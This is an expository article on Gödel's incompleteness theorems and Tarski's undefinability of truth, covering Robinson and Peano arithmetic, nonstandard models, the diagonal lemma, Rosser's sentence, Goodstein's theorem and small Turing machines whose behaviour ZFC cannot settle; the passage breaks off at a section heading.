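# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and what a formal theory can say about its own truth and models

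## Theories, proofs and models

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results about formal theories of arithmetic, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal theory is a set of axioms that an algorithm can recognise, together with everything that follows from them. The first theorem is that every consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic has some sentence in its own language that it neither proves nor disproves. The second is that no consistent theory with slightly more arithmetic proves the sentence that expresses its own consistency. Alfred Tarski's closely related theorem from 1933 is that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

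These results defeated David Hilbert's plan from the 1920s to find axioms that settle every mathematical question, and then to show by elementary means that those axioms never lead to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the first theorem concerns one theory at a time. A sentence that one theory leaves undecided is trivially a theorem of another, since anyone can add it as an axiom. The first theorem therefore doesn't show that there are truths nobody can prove, though it is often misread that way.

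### Axioms and proofs

A first-order language has logical symbols (¬ "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "if ... then", ∀ "for all", ∃ "there is", the equals sign and variables) and symbols for its subject. The language of arithmetic has five subject symbols: the constant 0, S for "the successor of", +, × and <. "First-order" means that the variables range over individual objects and never over sets of them. The term SS0 is the numeral for 2, and every natural number has such a numeral. A sentence is a formula in which every variable is governed by a quantifier. For example, ∃x(x < SS0) is a sentence, but x < SS0 is not, because it is true or false only once x has a value.

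Gitman, in *Logic I*, defines a proof from a theory T as a finite sequence of formulas. Each line is an axiom of logic, or an axiom of T, or follows from two earlier lines by modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. Even φ → φ takes five lines:

1. φ → ((φ → φ) → φ)
2. (φ → ((φ → φ) → φ)) → ((φ → (φ → φ)) → (φ → φ))
3. (φ → (φ → φ)) → (φ → φ)
4. φ → (φ → φ)
5. φ → φ

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are instances of logical axioms, line 3 follows from 1 and 2, and line 5 follows from 3 and 4. Checking this doesn't require understanding φ, so a computer can do it if it can tell which formulas are axioms. This is why the definition of a theory requires an algorithm for recognising them.

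Two theories of arithmetic matter most in what follows. The weaker is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, after Raphael Robinson. Its axioms hold for all x and y:

- Sx ≠ 0
- Sx = Sy → x = y
- x ≠ 0 → ∃z(x = Sz)
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x
- x < y ↔ ∃z(Sz + x = y)

Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction. For every formula φ(x) it has the axiom (φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀xφ(x). If 0 has the property that φ expresses, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but an algorithm can still recognise them. In *Incompleteness and Computability*, Zach (2025) describes an algorithm that reads φ off the end of a candidate sentence, then checks that the front has the matching form.

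### Truth in a structure

Nothing so far depends on what the symbols mean. Meaning comes in with a structure, which consists of a domain of objects and an interpretation of each non-logical symbol: an object for 0, functions on the domain for S, + and ×, a relation for <. Tarski's clauses then fix which formulas are true in a structure M, once each free variable has an object as its value:

- t = u is true when the terms t and u denote the same object, and t < u when their objects stand in the relation that interprets <.
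- ¬φ is true when φ is not true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true when φ and ψ are both true.
- φ ∨ ψ is true when at least one of them is true.
- φ → ψ is true when φ is not true or ψ is true.
- ∃xφ is true when φ is true for at least one object in the domain as the value of x.
- ∀xφ is true when φ is true for every object in the domain as the value of x.

Whether a sentence is true can depend on the structure. For example, ∀x∃y(x = y + y) is false in the natural numbers, because 1 is not twice any natural number, but true in the non-negative fractions. The clauses also give no procedure for finding out whether a sentence is true, because over an infinite domain the clause for ∀ depends on infinitely many cases, and no one can check them all.

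A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model ℕ has the natural numbers as its domain and gives the symbols their usual meaning. The axioms of Q are plainly true in ℕ, and Zach explains why every induction axiom is true there too. If the set of numbers that satisfy φ contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, then it contains 1, hence 2, and so on through all the natural numbers.

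Logical axioms are true in every structure, and modus ponens preserves truth, so a theorem of T is true in every model of T. We can therefore show that T does not prove a sentence by finding a model of T in which the sentence is false. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, adds one object, Augustus Caesar (A), to the natural numbers. A is its own successor, any sum with A in it is A, and any product with A in it is A, except that A × 0 and 0 × A are 0. Every axiom of Q is true in this structure. For instance, n + SA and S(n + A) are both A, as the second axiom for addition requires. But A = SA, so ∀x(x ≠ Sx) is false in this structure, and Q cannot prove that no number is its own successor. PA can prove this by induction: 0 ≠ S0, and if x ≠ Sx then Sx ≠ SSx, because different numbers have different successors.

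### Consistent, sound, complete

A theory is consistent when it proves no contradiction, and sound when all its theorems are true in ℕ. It is complete when it proves, for each sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation. Consistency and completeness depend only on what the theory proves, while soundness also depends on what is true in ℕ. A sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true in ℕ. No other implication holds between any two of these properties.

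| Axioms | Consistent | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | no |
| Q and ∃x(x = Sx) | yes | no | no |
| ∀x∀y(x = y) and ¬(0 < 0) | yes | no | yes |
| Presburger arithmetic (addition without multiplication) | yes | yes | yes |
| Q and 0 = S0 | no | no | yes |

Caesar's structure is a model of the axioms in the second row, so they are consistent, even though they are false of the numbers. The axioms in the third row allow only one object in the domain, which settles every sentence. The theory in the last row is trivially complete, because it is inconsistent and so proves every sentence. Presburger arithmetic is complete without being trivial, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it because its language can express too little.

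"Complete" and "sound" each have a second meaning, which *Incompleteness*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, distinguishes from the one above. A system of logical axioms and rules is sound when it proves only sentences that are true in every structure, and complete when it proves all such sentences.

First-order logic is complete in this second sense. Gödel proved this in 1929, two years before the incompleteness theorems. The result extends to theories, so **a sentence is provable from a theory T exactly when it is true in every model of T**. One direction holds because proofs preserve truth. The other follows from the claim that every consistent theory has a model. If T does not prove φ, then T together with ¬φ is consistent, so it has a model, and φ is false in that model of T. The hard part is building the model, and most textbooks now use a construction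 that Leon Henkin published in 1949.

Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems are compatible because the completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for what is true in *every* model of a theory. If T leaves φ undecided, then T with φ and T with ¬φ are both consistent, and each has a model. So φ is true in some models of T and false in others. For example, Q does not decide ∀x(x ≠ Sx), which is true in ℕ and false in Caesar's structure. Similarly, the axioms for groups do not settle whether xy = yx, because some groups are commutative and some are not. This is not a problem for the group axioms, which were never meant to describe a single group, but PA was meant to describe a single structure. Adding induction to Q settles ∀x(x ≠ Sx), but by the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory we get by adding axioms to Q still leaves some sentence undecided.

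### Models with extra numbers

A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. So if an infinite set of axioms leads to a contradiction, some finite part of it does too. Together with the completeness theorem, this implies the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a set of axioms has a model, the whole set has one.

We can add a new constant c to the language of arithmetic, and add to PA the axioms 0 < c, S0 < c, SS0 < c and so on for every numeral. Any finite part of the resulting set mentions only finitely many numerals, so ℕ is a model of that part if c names a large enough number. By compactness, the whole set has a model. This model satisfies all of PA but is nonstandard, because it contains an object larger than every ordinary natural number. The argument also works if we start from all the sentences that are true in ℕ instead of PA, so no set of first-order sentences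 describes the natural numbers and nothing else.

Gitman describes the structure of a nonstandard model. The object c has a successor and a predecessor, and these have their own, so c sits in a copy of the integers. The number 2c lies above that copy, and half of c (or of c + 1, if c is odd) lies below it but above every ordinary number. Another copy lies between any two. If the model is countable, its order is therefore ℕ followed by copies of the integers, with the copies ordered like the fractions and no first or last copy. The model also contains a positive number divisible by every positive ordinary number, because PA proves that for every b some positive number is divisible by everything from 1 to b, and b can be nonstandard.

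No formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the ordinary numbers in the model. Such a formula would be true of 0, and true of x + 1 whenever it was true of x. By the induction axiom for that formula, it would then be true of everything in the model, including c, which is not an ordinary number.

### Ranking sentences by their quantifiers

A quantifier is bounded when it has the form "for all x < t" or "there is an x < t". A formula with only bounded quantifiers is Δ0, and to check it for given numbers takes a finite search. "p is prime" is an example: 1 < p, and y × z ≠ p for all y < p and z < p. Unbounded quantifiers in front of a Δ0 formula give the rest of the ranking, called the arithmetical hierarchy:

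- A Σ1 sentence puts "there is" in front of a Δ0 formula. Example: there are x and y with y > 0 and x² = 2y² + 1.
- A Π1 sentence puts "for all" in front of a Δ0 formula. Example: Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.
- A Σ2 sentence puts "there is" in front of a Π1 formula. Example: there is a number x such that no y > x has both y and y + 2 prime.
- A Π2 sentence puts "for all" in front of a Σ1 formula. Example: the twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a y > x with y and y + 2 both prime.

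Each further level of Σn and Πn adds one more alternation of quantifiers. The negation of a Σn sentence is logically equivalent to a Πn sentence, and vice versa. For example, the Σ2 example is the negation of the Π2 one.

Q is a weak theory, but it proves every true Σ1 sentence. PA does too, because it contains Q. Logicians call this property Σ1-completeness and prove it in stages, from simpler sentences to more complex ones.

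Q proves the correct value of every sum and product of numerals. By its two axioms for addition, SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, and the axioms for × reduce any product to sums in the same way. The first two axioms of Q refute every false equation between numerals, because they let one strip an S from both sides until only one side is 0. Q also proves every true inequality between numerals and refutes every false one. It therefore correctly decides every combination of these equations and inequalities formed with ¬, ∧, ∨ and →.

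Heck leaves the next step, which handles bounded quantifiers, to the reader but supplies the two facts it needs. Q proves that nothing is less than 0, and that x < y exactly when Sx < Sy. Suppose that Q proves "if x < n, then x is one of 0, ..., n − 1", and take any x < n + 1. Either x is 0, or x = Sz for some z < n. In the second case, z is one of 0, ..., n − 1, so x is one of 1, ..., n. So Q proves the corresponding statement for n + 1. A bounded "for all" therefore reduces to a finite conjunction and a bounded "there is" to a finite disjunction, both of which Q can already decide.

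Q can then prove a true sentence that begins with an unbounded "there is" by proving one instance of it. The Σ1 example above is true because x = 3 and y = 2 satisfy it. Q proves by calculation that 3 × 3 and 2 × (2 × 2) + 1 both equal 9, and the existential sentence follows from this instance by logic.

No similar result holds for Π1 sentences. Q proves n ≠ Sn for each numeral n but does not prove ∀x(x ≠ Sx). However, Σ1-completeness implies that any Π1 sentence PA leaves undecided is true. For example, a proof that PA leaves Goldbach's conjecture undecided would also show that the conjecture is true. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA would disprove the conjecture by calculation. The conjecture would still fail in some models of PA, but every counterexample in them would be a nonstandard number.

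Sentences and proofs are finite, so numbers can code them. Checking a proof is a calculation of a kind that Q can already represent, so arithmetic can describe its own syntax. The semantics looks harder to handle because Tarski's clauses range over infinite domains, a theory has many different models, and Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. But that theorem only rules out defining truth for all sentences at once. Much of the semantics remains open, and the remaining question is how much of it the theory itself can express and prove.

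## Sentences about themselves and the first incompleteness theorem

The language of arithmetic has names for numbers but none for formulas. To use it to make statements about formulas, we assign each formula a number and look for arithmetical properties that match the properties of formulas we care about. Gödel did this in 1931, then constructed a sentence that is true exactly when the theory doesn't prove it.

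### Coding formulas

Gödel gave each symbol a number and used these numbers as exponents of successive primes. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses a version in which the symbol 0 has number 1 and the equals sign has number 5. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the list 1, 5, 1, and its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so we can recover the formula from 2430 by reading off the exponents. Some numbers don't code anything. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 codes nothing because it skips the prime 3.

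Proofs get codes in the same way, with the codes of their lines as exponents. These numbers are enormous, but nobody has to write them out.

The code of φ is its Gödel number, ⌜φ⌝. Inside a formula, ⌜φ⌝ stands for the numeral of that number, so ⌜0 = 0⌝ is 0 with 2430 S's in front. Properties of formulas correspond to properties of numbers. For instance, the symbol ¬ has number 6, so a formula begins with ¬ exactly when its code is divisible by 2⁶ but not by 2⁷.

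Any other code works equally well if an algorithm can translate in both directions. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, prefers to treat the symbols as digits, as hexadecimal notation does with the letters A to F, so that each formula is itself a number.

### Why the theory can check proofs

Let Prf(x, y) be a formula for "x codes a proof in T of the formula that y codes". An algorithm can check whether this holds for two given numbers by decoding x, checking the proof line by line and comparing the last line with y. According to Oberhoff, Gödel needed 46 definitions over four pages to show that arithmetic can describe this check. Today it is obvious that a computer can do the check, so we only need to show that arithmetic can describe whatever a computer does.

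A theory *represents* a relation if it has a formula that it proves for all numbers that stand in the relation and refutes for all others. Q represents every relation that an algorithm can decide.

The run of an algorithm is a list of stages, so to describe a run in arithmetic, we need to describe finite lists using only addition and multiplication. Gödel did this with remainders. For every finite list of numbers, there are numbers a and b such that dividing a by 1 + b, 1 + 2b, 1 + 3b and so on leaves the numbers in the list as remainders. For the list 1, 5, 1, we can take a = 131 and b = 4, because dividing 131 by 5, 9 and 13 leaves 1, 5 and 1. We can therefore write "The algorithm answers yes on input n" as the Σ1 sentence "There is a number that codes a run that starts from n and ends in yes."

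Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it proves this one whenever the answer is yes. But it also has to refute the formula when the answer is no, and Σ1-completeness doesn't guarantee that. We can fix this by using the longer formula "some number codes a run that ends in yes, and no smaller number codes a run that ends in no". Suppose the answer is no and k codes the run. Q proves that no number up to k codes a run ending in yes. Any number above k fails the second condition, because k is smaller and codes a run ending in no. Q also proves that every number is either at most k or greater than k, so it refutes the formula.

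A theory T that contains Q therefore proves Prf(n, m) when n codes a proof of formula m and refutes it otherwise. Provability is expressed by the Σ1 formula Prov(y), defined as ∃xPrf(x, y), "some number codes a proof of y". If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝), because it can verify the proof. If T doesn't prove φ, then T refutes each of Prf(0, ⌜φ⌝), Prf(1, ⌜φ⌝) and so on. **It doesn't follow that T refutes Prov(⌜φ⌝)**, which would take a single proof covering all numbers.

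### The diagonal lemma

The next step is to build sentences that refer to their own codes. By the diagonal lemma, for every formula φ(x) whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence D such that Q proves D ↔ φ(⌜D⌝).

For any number n, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence we get by replacing the variable x in the formula with code n by the numeral for n. For example, x = 0 has the code 2¹² × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 4,976,640, so sub(4,976,640) is the code of a false sentence equating 4,976,640 with 0. An algorithm can compute sub, so Q has a formula Sub(x, y) that represents it, meaning that for each n, Q proves that sub(n) is the only y for which Sub(n, y) holds.

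1. Given φ(x), let ψ(x) be φ(sub(x)). The language has no symbol for sub, so written out in full this is ∃y(Sub(x, y) ∧ φ(y)).
2. Let m be the code of ψ(x), and let D be the sentence ψ(m).
3. By definition, sub(m) is the code of what we get by putting m for x in formula number m. Formula number m is ψ(x), so the result is ψ(m), which is D. Hence sub(m) = ⌜D⌝, and Q proves this by calculation.
4. D is φ(sub(m)), and Q proves that sub(m) is ⌜D⌝. So Q proves D ↔ φ(⌜D⌝).

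D can refer to its own code without circularity because it contains the numeral for m and a description of how to calculate ⌜D⌝ from m, rather than the numeral for ⌜D⌝ itself. The same trick works in English. The sentence "'forms an unprovable sentence when it follows its own quotation' forms an unprovable sentence when it follows its own quotation" is about itself, though it doesn't contain the words "this sentence".

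Self-reference of this kind is usually harmless. For example, if φ(x) is "x is even", then D is true and Q proves it, because every formula has an even code in the prime coding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the lemma only makes D and φ(⌜D⌝) provably equivalent, and doesn't give them the same meaning. For example, if the code of 0 = 0 is 2430, Q proves that 0 = 0 is equivalent to "2430 is even", because it proves both. But 0 = 0 is not a statement about its own code.

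### A sentence that the theory leaves undecided

Let T be a theory that contains Q, and apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Prov(x). The result is the Gödel sentence G of T, for which T proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

**If T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.** If T proved G, some number would code the proof, so T would prove Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, T would also prove ¬G and so be inconsistent.

**If T is 1-consistent, it doesn't prove ¬G.** A theory that contains Q is 1-consistent when it proves no false Σ1 sentence. Suppose T proved ¬G. By the equivalence, it would also prove the Σ1 sentence Prov(⌜G⌝). But a 1-consistent theory is consistent, so T doesn't prove G, and Prov(⌜G⌝) is false. T would therefore prove a false Σ1 sentence, which contradicts its 1-consistency.

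Gödel assumed that T is ω-consistent, which is a stronger assumption than 1-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no formula A for which it refutes A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, yet proves ∃xA(x). Restricting this requirement to Σ1 formulas gives 1-consistency.

An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent. One example is Q together with ∃x(x = Sx). This theory is consistent because it has Caesar's structure as a model, but it is ω-inconsistent because it refutes n = Sn for every numeral n.

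Consistency alone is not enough for the second half of Gödel's argument. Take PA with ¬G as a new axiom, where G is the Gödel sentence of PA. This theory is consistent, because PA doesn't prove G. The new axiom implies that PA proves G, and hence that PA + ¬G proves a contradiction. From a contradiction everything follows, including the Gödel sentence G′ of PA + ¬G. This reasoning can be carried out inside PA + ¬G, which therefore proves "PA + ¬G proves G′", and this is equivalent to ¬G′. So PA + ¬G refutes its own Gödel sentence.

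PA + ¬G is nonetheless incomplete, because J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936 a different sentence that needs only consistency. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence R that T proves equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code". In symbols:

R ↔ ∀y(Prf(y, ⌜R⌝) → ∃z < y Prf(z, ⌜¬R⌝)).

- Suppose that a consistent T proves R, and let n code the proof. There is no proof of ¬R, so T can go through the numbers below n and verify that none of them codes one. T therefore proves that n codes a proof of R and that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬R. This refutes R, so T is inconsistent after all.
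- Suppose instead that a consistent T proves ¬R, and let n code that proof. There is no proof of R, so T can verify that no number up to n codes one. For any y above n, n itself is a smaller code of a proof of ¬R. T knows that these two cases cover all numbers, so it proves R. Again T is inconsistent.

So every consistent theory that contains Q is incomplete. The argument also shows how to write down an undecided sentence, which the shorter proof from Tarski's theorem does not.

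### Why G is true and why adding it doesn't help

If T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true in ℕ. T doesn't prove G, so no number codes a proof of G, and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is true in ℕ. The equivalence between G and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is a theorem of Q, and all theorems of Q are true in ℕ, so G is true in ℕ as well. This argument doesn't require T to be sound. For instance, if G is the Gödel sentence of PA, then the Gödel sentence of PA + ¬G is true even though that theory refutes it.

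This is why people often describe G as "true but unprovable", though "unprovable" here only means that T does not prove it. The argument that G is true assumes that T is consistent, and without a reason to think so, we have no reason to think G true. G is false in some models of T, but in these only nonstandard numbers satisfy Prf(x, ⌜G⌝).

If we add G to T as an axiom, proofs in the new theory can also use G. The new theory therefore needs a different provability formula from Prov, which covers only proofs from the axioms of T. The diagonal lemma turns this formula into a new Gödel sentence, which the new theory doesn't prove if it is consistent. Adding that sentence leads to a third, and so on. Even if we add the whole infinite sequence at once, the theorem still applies, because an algorithm can produce these sentences one after another and so recognise them as axioms.

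By the first incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains Q can be complete only if no algorithm can recognise a set of axioms from which exactly its sentences follow. The set of all sentences true in ℕ is such a theory, since it is consistent, contains Q, and includes every sentence or its negation.

### Theories that are complete

Gödel's paper dealt with a version of the system in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* and certain extensions of it. The general theorem required a precise definition of "algorithm", which Alan Turing and others supplied in 1936. The theorem also covers theories whose language isn't arithmetical, if they can define the natural numbers and prove the axioms of Q about them. The most important example is ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of mathematics.

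The first incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, which lacks multiplication and is complete. The corresponding theory with multiplication but not addition is also complete. When a theory is complete, an algorithm can decide any sentence in its language by listing all the proofs until it finds one of the sentence or its negation.

Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is also complete, by finding a method for removing quantifiers. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent over the reals to b² ≥ 4c, which doesn't mention x. Removing all the quantifiers from a sentence leaves claims about particular numbers, such as 3 < 5, which can be proved or disproved from the axioms by calculation.

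The real numbers include the natural numbers and have both addition and multiplication, but no formula in the language of the theory defines the natural numbers. A formula without quantifiers is a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities, and the reals that satisfy it always form a finite number of intervals and isolated points, whereas the natural numbers are infinitely many isolated points.

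Presburger arithmetic has a similar limitation. If a set of natural numbers is definable by addition alone, its pattern eventually repeats with a fixed period. The gaps between the squares keep growing, so "x is a square" is not definable, and therefore multiplication isn't either. Without multiplication, we can't use remainders to code lists.

### Two undecided statements from outside logic

PA fails to decide some statements that arise in ordinary mathematics, as well as the sentences that Gödel and Rosser built for the purpose. One example is Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. It concerns sequences of numbers that follow a simple rule. To get the second term, we write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, write the exponents in the same way, replace every 2 with a 3, and subtract 1. To get the third, we write the second term in the same way in base 3, replace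 every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1, and so on.

Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence reaches 0.

The proof uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. At each stage, replace the current base with the first infinite ordinal, ω:

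| Number | In its base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 |

Changing the base makes the number larger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so the number must reach 0.

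PA proves each individual case, such as "the sequence that starts from 4 reaches 0", because each is a true Σ1 sentence. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA doesn't prove the general statement. As the starting number increases, the number of steps grows faster than any computable function that PA can prove has a value for every input. PA doesn't refute the general statement either, because it is true and PA is sound.

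ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem but leaves other statements undecided, including some about specific computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite number of states and an endless tape. At each step, its state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine that searches through the proofs of a theory T and stops if it finds a proof that it never stops. If it found one, it would stop, and T would prove that too, because "the machine stops" would be a true Σ1 sentence. T would then be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the machine runs forever, and T cannot prove that it does. This is essentially Gödel's argument with a machine in place of a sentence.

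The smallest known examples for ZFC have a simpler design. Each machine lists the proofs of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and stops if one ends in 0 = 1. Leaving out choice makes no difference here, because ZF and ZFC prove that the same machines run forever. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZFC cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. If ZFC is also 1-consistent, it doesn't prove that the machine stops, because that is a false Σ1 sentence.

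*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents a machine with 7,910 states. The proof that its behavior is independent of ZFC depends on a result for which Harvey Friedman has not published a proof. Later machines avoid this dependence and are much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 748-state machine by Stefan O'Rear from 2016 and a 432-state machine by Andrew Wade from August 2025. Four new records followed in October 2026, and **the current one is 215 states**, set by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October. Reshetnikov also wrote a formal proof for this machine in the proof-checking program Rocq, with help from the AI model Claude.

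These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that eventually stops when started on a blank tape. If ZFC proved the true value of BB(215), it could also prove whether Reshetnikov's machine stops, since that can be checked by simulating the machine for that many steps. So ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215), or of BB(n) for any larger n.

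Mathematicians have proved the value of BB(5) by methods that ZFC can formalise, so the first value that ZFC cannot determine is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson suggests that it might be as early as BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9).

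## Why a theory cannot define its own truth

The formula Prov is true of exactly the codes of provable sentences. Tarski's theorem is that arithmetic has no such formula for true sentences. It comes in two forms:

- **No formula of arithmetic is true in ℕ of exactly the codes of the sentences that are true in ℕ.**
- **If T is a consistent theory that contains Q, then no formula W(x) in its language is such that T proves W(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ.**

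Sentences of the form W(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ are called T-biconditionals, where "T" stands for truth, not for the theory. Tarski used them to test whether a definition of truth is adequate. For example, the definition should imply that "2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. If a sound theory proves all the T-biconditionals for some W, then they are all true, so W is true of exactly the true sentences.

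### The liar in arithmetic

Both proofs adapt the ancient liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

Let W(x) be any formula whose only free variable is x. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L such that Q proves

L ↔ ¬W(⌜L⌝).

Suppose that W is true in ℕ of exactly the codes of true sentences. Then W(⌜L⌝) is true if and only if L is true. But the equivalence is a theorem of Q, so it is true in ℕ, and it implies that W(⌜L⌝) is true if and only if L is false. This is a contradiction, so no formula W satisfies the supposition.

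Suppose that T contains Q and proves every T-biconditional for W. One of these is W(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together with the equivalence above, it implies L ↔ ¬L, so T is inconsistent.

The liar sentence is a paradox in English because English has the word "true" and we can't easily give it up. In arithmetic, the argument only shows that no formula defines truth. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that we can't get rid of the Gödel sentence G in the same way. The provability formula Prov does exist, so G exists too.

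### The theorem holds in every model

L ↔ ¬W(⌜L⌝) logically implies ¬(W(⌜L⌝) ↔ L). So for every formula W, Q refutes one of the T-biconditionals, and the proof of the diagonal lemma shows which one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski*, Tarski originally stated his theorem as the claim that, however we define the truth predicate, we can derive the negation of some T-biconditional.

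For example, let W(x) be "x is even". In the prime coding, every sentence has an even code, so W is true of every sentence. L is then equivalent to "the code of L is odd", which is false. If W is Prov for PA, then L is the Gödel sentence G.

Every theorem of Q is true in every model of PA, so the T-biconditional for L fails in all of these models. No formula of arithmetic therefore defines truth in any of them. Prov, for example, does not define truth in ℕ, where G is true and Prov(⌜G⌝) is false, or in a model of PA + ¬G, where G is false and Prov(⌜G⌝) is true.

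However, some nonstandard models contain a number that encodes the truth value, in that model, of every sentence of arithmetic. To find such a model, add a constant c to the language, and for each arithmetical sentence φ add to PA the axiom "φ if and only if the ⌜φ⌝th prime divides c". Any finite part of this set involves only finitely many sentences φ, so it is true in ℕ when c is the product of the primes for the true ones. By compactness, the whole set has a model.

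This doesn't contradict Tarski's theorem, because the liar sentence for "the xth prime divides c" contains the constant c, and the new axioms only cover sentences without c. The number c must also be nonstandard, because it has infinitely many prime divisors and an ordinary positive number has only finitely many.

### Why a definition would need infinite sets

The liar argument doesn't tell us what goes wrong when we try to write down a definition of truth. For a finite number of sentences, nothing goes wrong. Conde, in *Gödel, Tarski y la paradoja del mentiroso*, explains Tarski's method with a language of ten sentences, and it works equally well with two. If the sentences are 0 = 0 and Goldbach's conjecture, we can define "x is true" as follows:

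- x is ⌜0 = 0⌝, and 0 = 0; or
- x is the code of Goldbach's conjecture, and every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

This definition is correct even though nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. But a definition of this kind for all of arithmetic would need a clause for each of infinitely many sentences, and a formula can't be infinitely long.

Recursion often lets us replace an infinite list of cases with a finite rule. For example, we can define factorials by 0! = 1 and (n + 1)! = (n + 1) × n!. To express "y = x!" as a single formula, we write "there is a finite list that starts with 1, follows the rule at each step, and reaches y after x steps". A number can code this list, so arithmetic can express the definition.

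Tarski's clauses are recursive too, since they determine the truth value of a sentence from the truth values of simpler sentences. We might therefore try to define "φ is true" as "there is a set S of sentences that obeys Tarski's clauses and contains φ". To obey the clause for "for all", S must contain ∀xψ(x) exactly when it contains ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. **So S has to be infinite, but an ordinary number can only code a finite set.**

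Another approach omits S and interprets each quantifier in φ with an arithmetical quantifier in the definition. This gives a partial truth predicate, which is correct for sentences up to a fixed complexity. It can't cover all sentences, because the definition has a fixed number of quantifiers and a sentence can have any number.

The liar argument makes this limit precise. Suppose that some Σn formula is true of exactly the true Πn sentences. Its negation is equivalent to a Πn formula, so we can choose the liar sentence L to be a Πn sentence, and the contradiction follows as before. Every formula of arithmetic is equivalent to a Σn formula for some n, so it fails to define truth for the Πn sentences. A formula with more quantifiers can define truth for these sentences, but it fails for sentences at a higher level.

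### Languages that can define arithmetical truth

Second-order arithmetic has variables for natural numbers and for sets of them. It can therefore express "there is a set S of sentences that obeys Tarski's clauses and contains φ", where the members of S are the sentences' codes. *Undefinability vs. Definability of Satisfaction and Truth* shows that a weak fragment of second-order arithmetic is enough. Set theory can also express this statement, because sets of numbers are among the objects it describes.

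But neither language can define its own truth, because the liar argument applies to them too. Using Tarski's clauses to define truth also fails, for a similar reason as before. In second-order arithmetic, the truth of "for every set X of numbers, ψ(X)" depends on every set of numbers, and most of these have no name in the language. So S would have to contain pairs of a formula and a set of numbers that satisfies it, instead of sentences. A single set of numbers can code one such pair, but not a collection with a pair for every set of numbers.

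Set theory can define truth for second-order arithmetic, because it also has sets of sets of numbers. For the language of set theory itself, S would need pairs for every set, and no set is large enough to contain them all.

Tarski met this problem in a system with variables for individuals, for classes of individuals, for classes of such classes, and so on through all finite levels. In the Polish text of 1933, he used the same system as his metatheory and proved that he couldn't define truth for the system's language there. In a postscript to the German translation of 1935, he allowed stronger metatheories, including set theory, in which he could define it. He required the metalanguage to be of higher order than the language whose truth it defines. Logicians today usually use informal set theory for this purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* notes.

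Set theory can define arithmetical truth without producing the liar paradox. Let True(x) be a formula of set theory that defines arithmetical truth. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D of set theory that is equivalent to ¬True(⌜D⌝). D contains the formula True, which is about sets, so D isn't a sentence of arithmetic. True holds only of arithmetical sentences, so it doesn't hold of D, and D is therefore true. A contradiction would also require the T-biconditional for D, which the definition doesn't imply.

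### How far truth lies above the definable sets

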